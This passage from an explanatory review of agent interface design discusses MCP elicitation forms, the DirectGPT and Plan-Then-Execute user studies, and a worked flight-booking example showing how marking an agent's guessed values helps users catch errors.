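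Some of the chat errors occurred because participants had trouble carrying out correct advice. When they were asked to find the most fuel-efficient car, the assistant usually advised them to sort the cars by miles per gallon. Some couldn't find the small, unlabelled sort icon, so they compared only the cars visible on the screen and gave answers such as the Audi 5000S. The study provides less evidence about how precisely people can state a request, because participants used DOMSteer to get help with a task rather than to hand it over.

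### How a tool can ask for a missing value

Agents increasingly need a standard way to put a form in front of a user. The Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, has a feature for this called elicitation. In the current version, which Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) sets out, a flight booking could work like this:

1. The agent calls the airline's booking tool with the details it has.
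2. The tool replies that it needs more input, and sends a short message and a description of the fields.
3. The application shows the traveller a form, which she can fill in, decline or close.
4. The application repeats the original call with her answers, and the tool continues.

Tools previously opened a separate request to the application mid-task, but Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) ended support for that method.

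A field can hold text, a number, a yes or no, or a choice from a list. The tool can require an answer and set limits, such as a date format or a maximum. The application must make clear which service is requesting the information, and must let the user review and change her answers before sending them. Passwords and payment credentials can't go in these forms. The tool sends the user to enter them on a web page instead, so they never pass through the language model.

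The protocol distinguishes declining a form from closing it without choosing, and neither counts as acceptance. A tool that follows these rules can't treat a traveller's silence as approval. A proposal would add the same forms and responses to the Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard for connecting agents to the programs people use them in.

The forms are deliberately simple and can't contain a list of passengers, each with a name and a baggage allowance, so a family booking would need many separate fields or several forms. Software can check the format of an answer, as one of the Model Context Protocol software development kits does before the tool reads it, but a format check can't detect that a user entered Thursday's date when they meant Friday's.

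A more serious limit is that the tool receives only what the agent sends. Suppose the traveller never mentioned baggage and the agent entered "no bag". The call is complete, and nothing in it shows the airline's software that she didn't choose this. The airline could ask every customer to confirm every value, but that would bring back the needless questions that people learn to click through. Elicitation therefore works best for gaps the agent has left open, and it needs to be combined with other checks for gaps the agent has already filled.

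### Pointing instead of describing

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2023) lets users select part of a text, program or picture and then type what should happen to it. For example, a writer can select two repetitive words and type "synonym". Users can also drag objects into the prompt, so that "draw a line from here to there" refers to two exact places. Each prompt becomes a reusable button, and users can undo any change.

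Twelve people, all with experience of programming and ChatGPT, did 288 editing tasks in total, half with DirectGPT and half with a copy of ChatGPT's interface. Both interfaces used GPT-3.5, which is now very old.

| | ChatGPT copy | DirectGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 1 min 57 s | 56 s |
| Prompts per task | 3.67 | 1.90 |
| Words per prompt | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| Users' own rating of closeness to the target, out of 5 | 3.89 | 4.84 |

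Some of this advantage would shrink with a better model. GPT-3.5 often removed a smiley face's eyes when users asked it to remove the nose. But DirectGPT also protected the rest of the document in a way that didn't depend on the model. When a user selected a phrase, the software had the model rewrite only that phrase, then put the result back in the same place, so nothing else could change. With the ChatGPT copy, users had to read the whole text to check that nothing else had changed, which one participant called "basically impossible".

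Pointing did not clearly bring people closer to the target when they edited code. Several said that code is easy to refer to in words, for example as "the first inner for loop". Pointing seems to help most when the object has no convenient name.

Selecting an item could also help with vague references such as "the old one", which misled the coding agents in Ji and colleagues' tests. A developer who picks the old branch from a list avoids that problem if the list includes every match. Her instruction can still be vague about the action, as in "Tidy this up", even when "this" refers to a single folder.

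Selecting many objects by hand is slow, so Masson and colleagues suggest letting users describe a group and then adjust the selection. A traveller could type "everything I booked for the Denver trip", see 15 bookings highlighted, and deselect the hotel she still needs before cancelling the rest.

### Trusting a plan that looks right

A plan puts the agent's intended actions in one place before it starts, much as a summary page does for a form. The share of plans that developers reject doesn't show whether they notice the bad ones. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing that. In the study, 248 people worked on six everyday tasks with an agent built on GPT-3.5. Three of its plans were flawed and three were correct. Some participants could edit the plan, some could check each action as the agent carried it out, some could do both and some neither.

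The table covers the two groups that couldn't intervene once the agent had started. The trust figures are for the group that couldn't edit the plan and are calculated from the study's published scores.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Correct result, no editing | Correct result, editing allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% | 10% |
| Pay off a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% | 66% |
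| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% | 36% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% | 75% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% | 3% |

On average, 86% of people trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust barely depended on whether the plan was correct. He and colleagues think people were misled because even the flawed plans were clear and logical and covered most of the request.

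The scoring was rather strict. The credit card plan counted as flawed but usually led to the right result, so trusting it wasn't unreasonable. The currency plan is a better test, because it never worked unless somebody changed it. It put two transactions into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but a user who only compared the plan with her request would have found both transactions there. To see the problem, she had to think about how the agent would carry out the plan.

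Editing the plans slightly improved results on the currency task and worsened them on the alarm task. When the researchers included the groups who could check each action, these were the only two tasks where editing made a statistically significant difference. Participants deleted steps about twice as often as they added them, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. Participants may have removed details that the agent needed.

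A correct plan didn't guarantee a correct result either. On the Japan task, the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Letting people check each action, but not edit the plan, raised the success rate from 6% to 23%, so most people still missed the problem. Across the study, 235 of the 717 tasks with a high-quality plan failed. In nearly half of these failures, the agent entered a wrong value for an action. Current agents would make far fewer such mistakes, but a user who approves a plan still depends on the agent to turn the plan's text into the right values.

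### One booking, from sentence to ticket

A good mixed design would combine several of these features. Suppose the traveller says, "Get me to Boston on Friday, not too early, I've got a meeting at three." The system shows her this before buying anything:

| Field | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Boston | You said "to Boston" |
| Date | Friday 12 June | You said "on Friday" |
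| Leave after | 9:00 | Guess, from "not too early" |
| Arrive by | 14:00 | Guess, from "a meeting at three" |
| Flight | 10:15 | Guess, cheapest that fits |
| Fare | Non-refundable, $180 | Guess, cheapest |
| Checked bag | None | Guess, from your last four trips |

The meeting might move, so she changes the fare to refundable. The airline has no refundable seats left on the 10:15, so the system switches to the 10:40 and marks the new flight and the new price of $240 as changes. She presses a button labelled "Buy this ticket for $240". Ordinary software then sends the values on the screen to the airline. If a language model rewrote them first, she might not get what she approved.

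She reached one exact booking by correcting a single field instead of answering seven yes-or-no questions. The last column also shows the words or records behind each guess. This is more useful than a colour because she can judge whether nine o'clock is a fair reading of "not too early". A guard such as ProvenanceGuard, which already traces values to their sources, could supply this information.

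### When guesses look like instructions

If the form leaves out the last column, "None" appears beside "Checked bag" in the same type as "Boston", and nothing shows that the traveller supplied "Boston" but not "None". If she is in a hurry, she has no reason to review the baggage entry before the destination.

Suppose a form has ten values, three of them marked as guesses, and exactly one value is wrong. The user has time to check three. Without the marks, she picks three at random and has a 30% chance of finding the mistake. With the marks, she checks the three guesses, so her chance of finding the mistake is the probability that it is in one of them. The marks help if that probability is above 30%.

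Below that, the labels do harm. If the system mishears "Boston" as "Austin", it will label Austin as something the user said, which will draw her attention away from the error. Designers should therefore make the destination, date and price prominent, whether the user stated them or the system guessed them. None of the experiments described here isolated the effect of marking guesses from the effect of the rest of the interface, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

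Unmarked guesses can also influence later bookings. Suppose the agent guesses "no bag" on the first trip, and the traveller approves the form without noticing. If the system records this as her choice, it becomes evidence for the same guess on the second trip. By the fifth, the agent has four records of her choosing no bag, although she never made that choice. To prevent this, the system has to record which values she chose and which she left unchanged.

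### When the form has no place for the meeting

The form can also lose a requirement when every value on it is correct. Suppose it has no "Arrive by" field. When the system sorts the traveller's sentence into the available fields, it leaves out the meeting and picks a cheap flight that lands at 14:40. The city and date are correct, the departure isn't too early, and the system has marked its guesses. She approves the form and arrives late for the meeting she had mentioned.

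Some participants in the study of app designers noticed a milder version of this. They said long descriptions "thinned out" when the system sorted them into fields. The researchers propose keeping the user's original text visible beside the fields and letting her preserve important phrases word for word. A booking system could also list the parts of her request it hasn't used. The line "Not used: I've got a meeting at three" would alert her to the problem before she paid.

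That works only if she mentioned the meeting. If she had asked only for a flight on Friday, the system would have no unused words to show and would have to ask when she needed to arrive.
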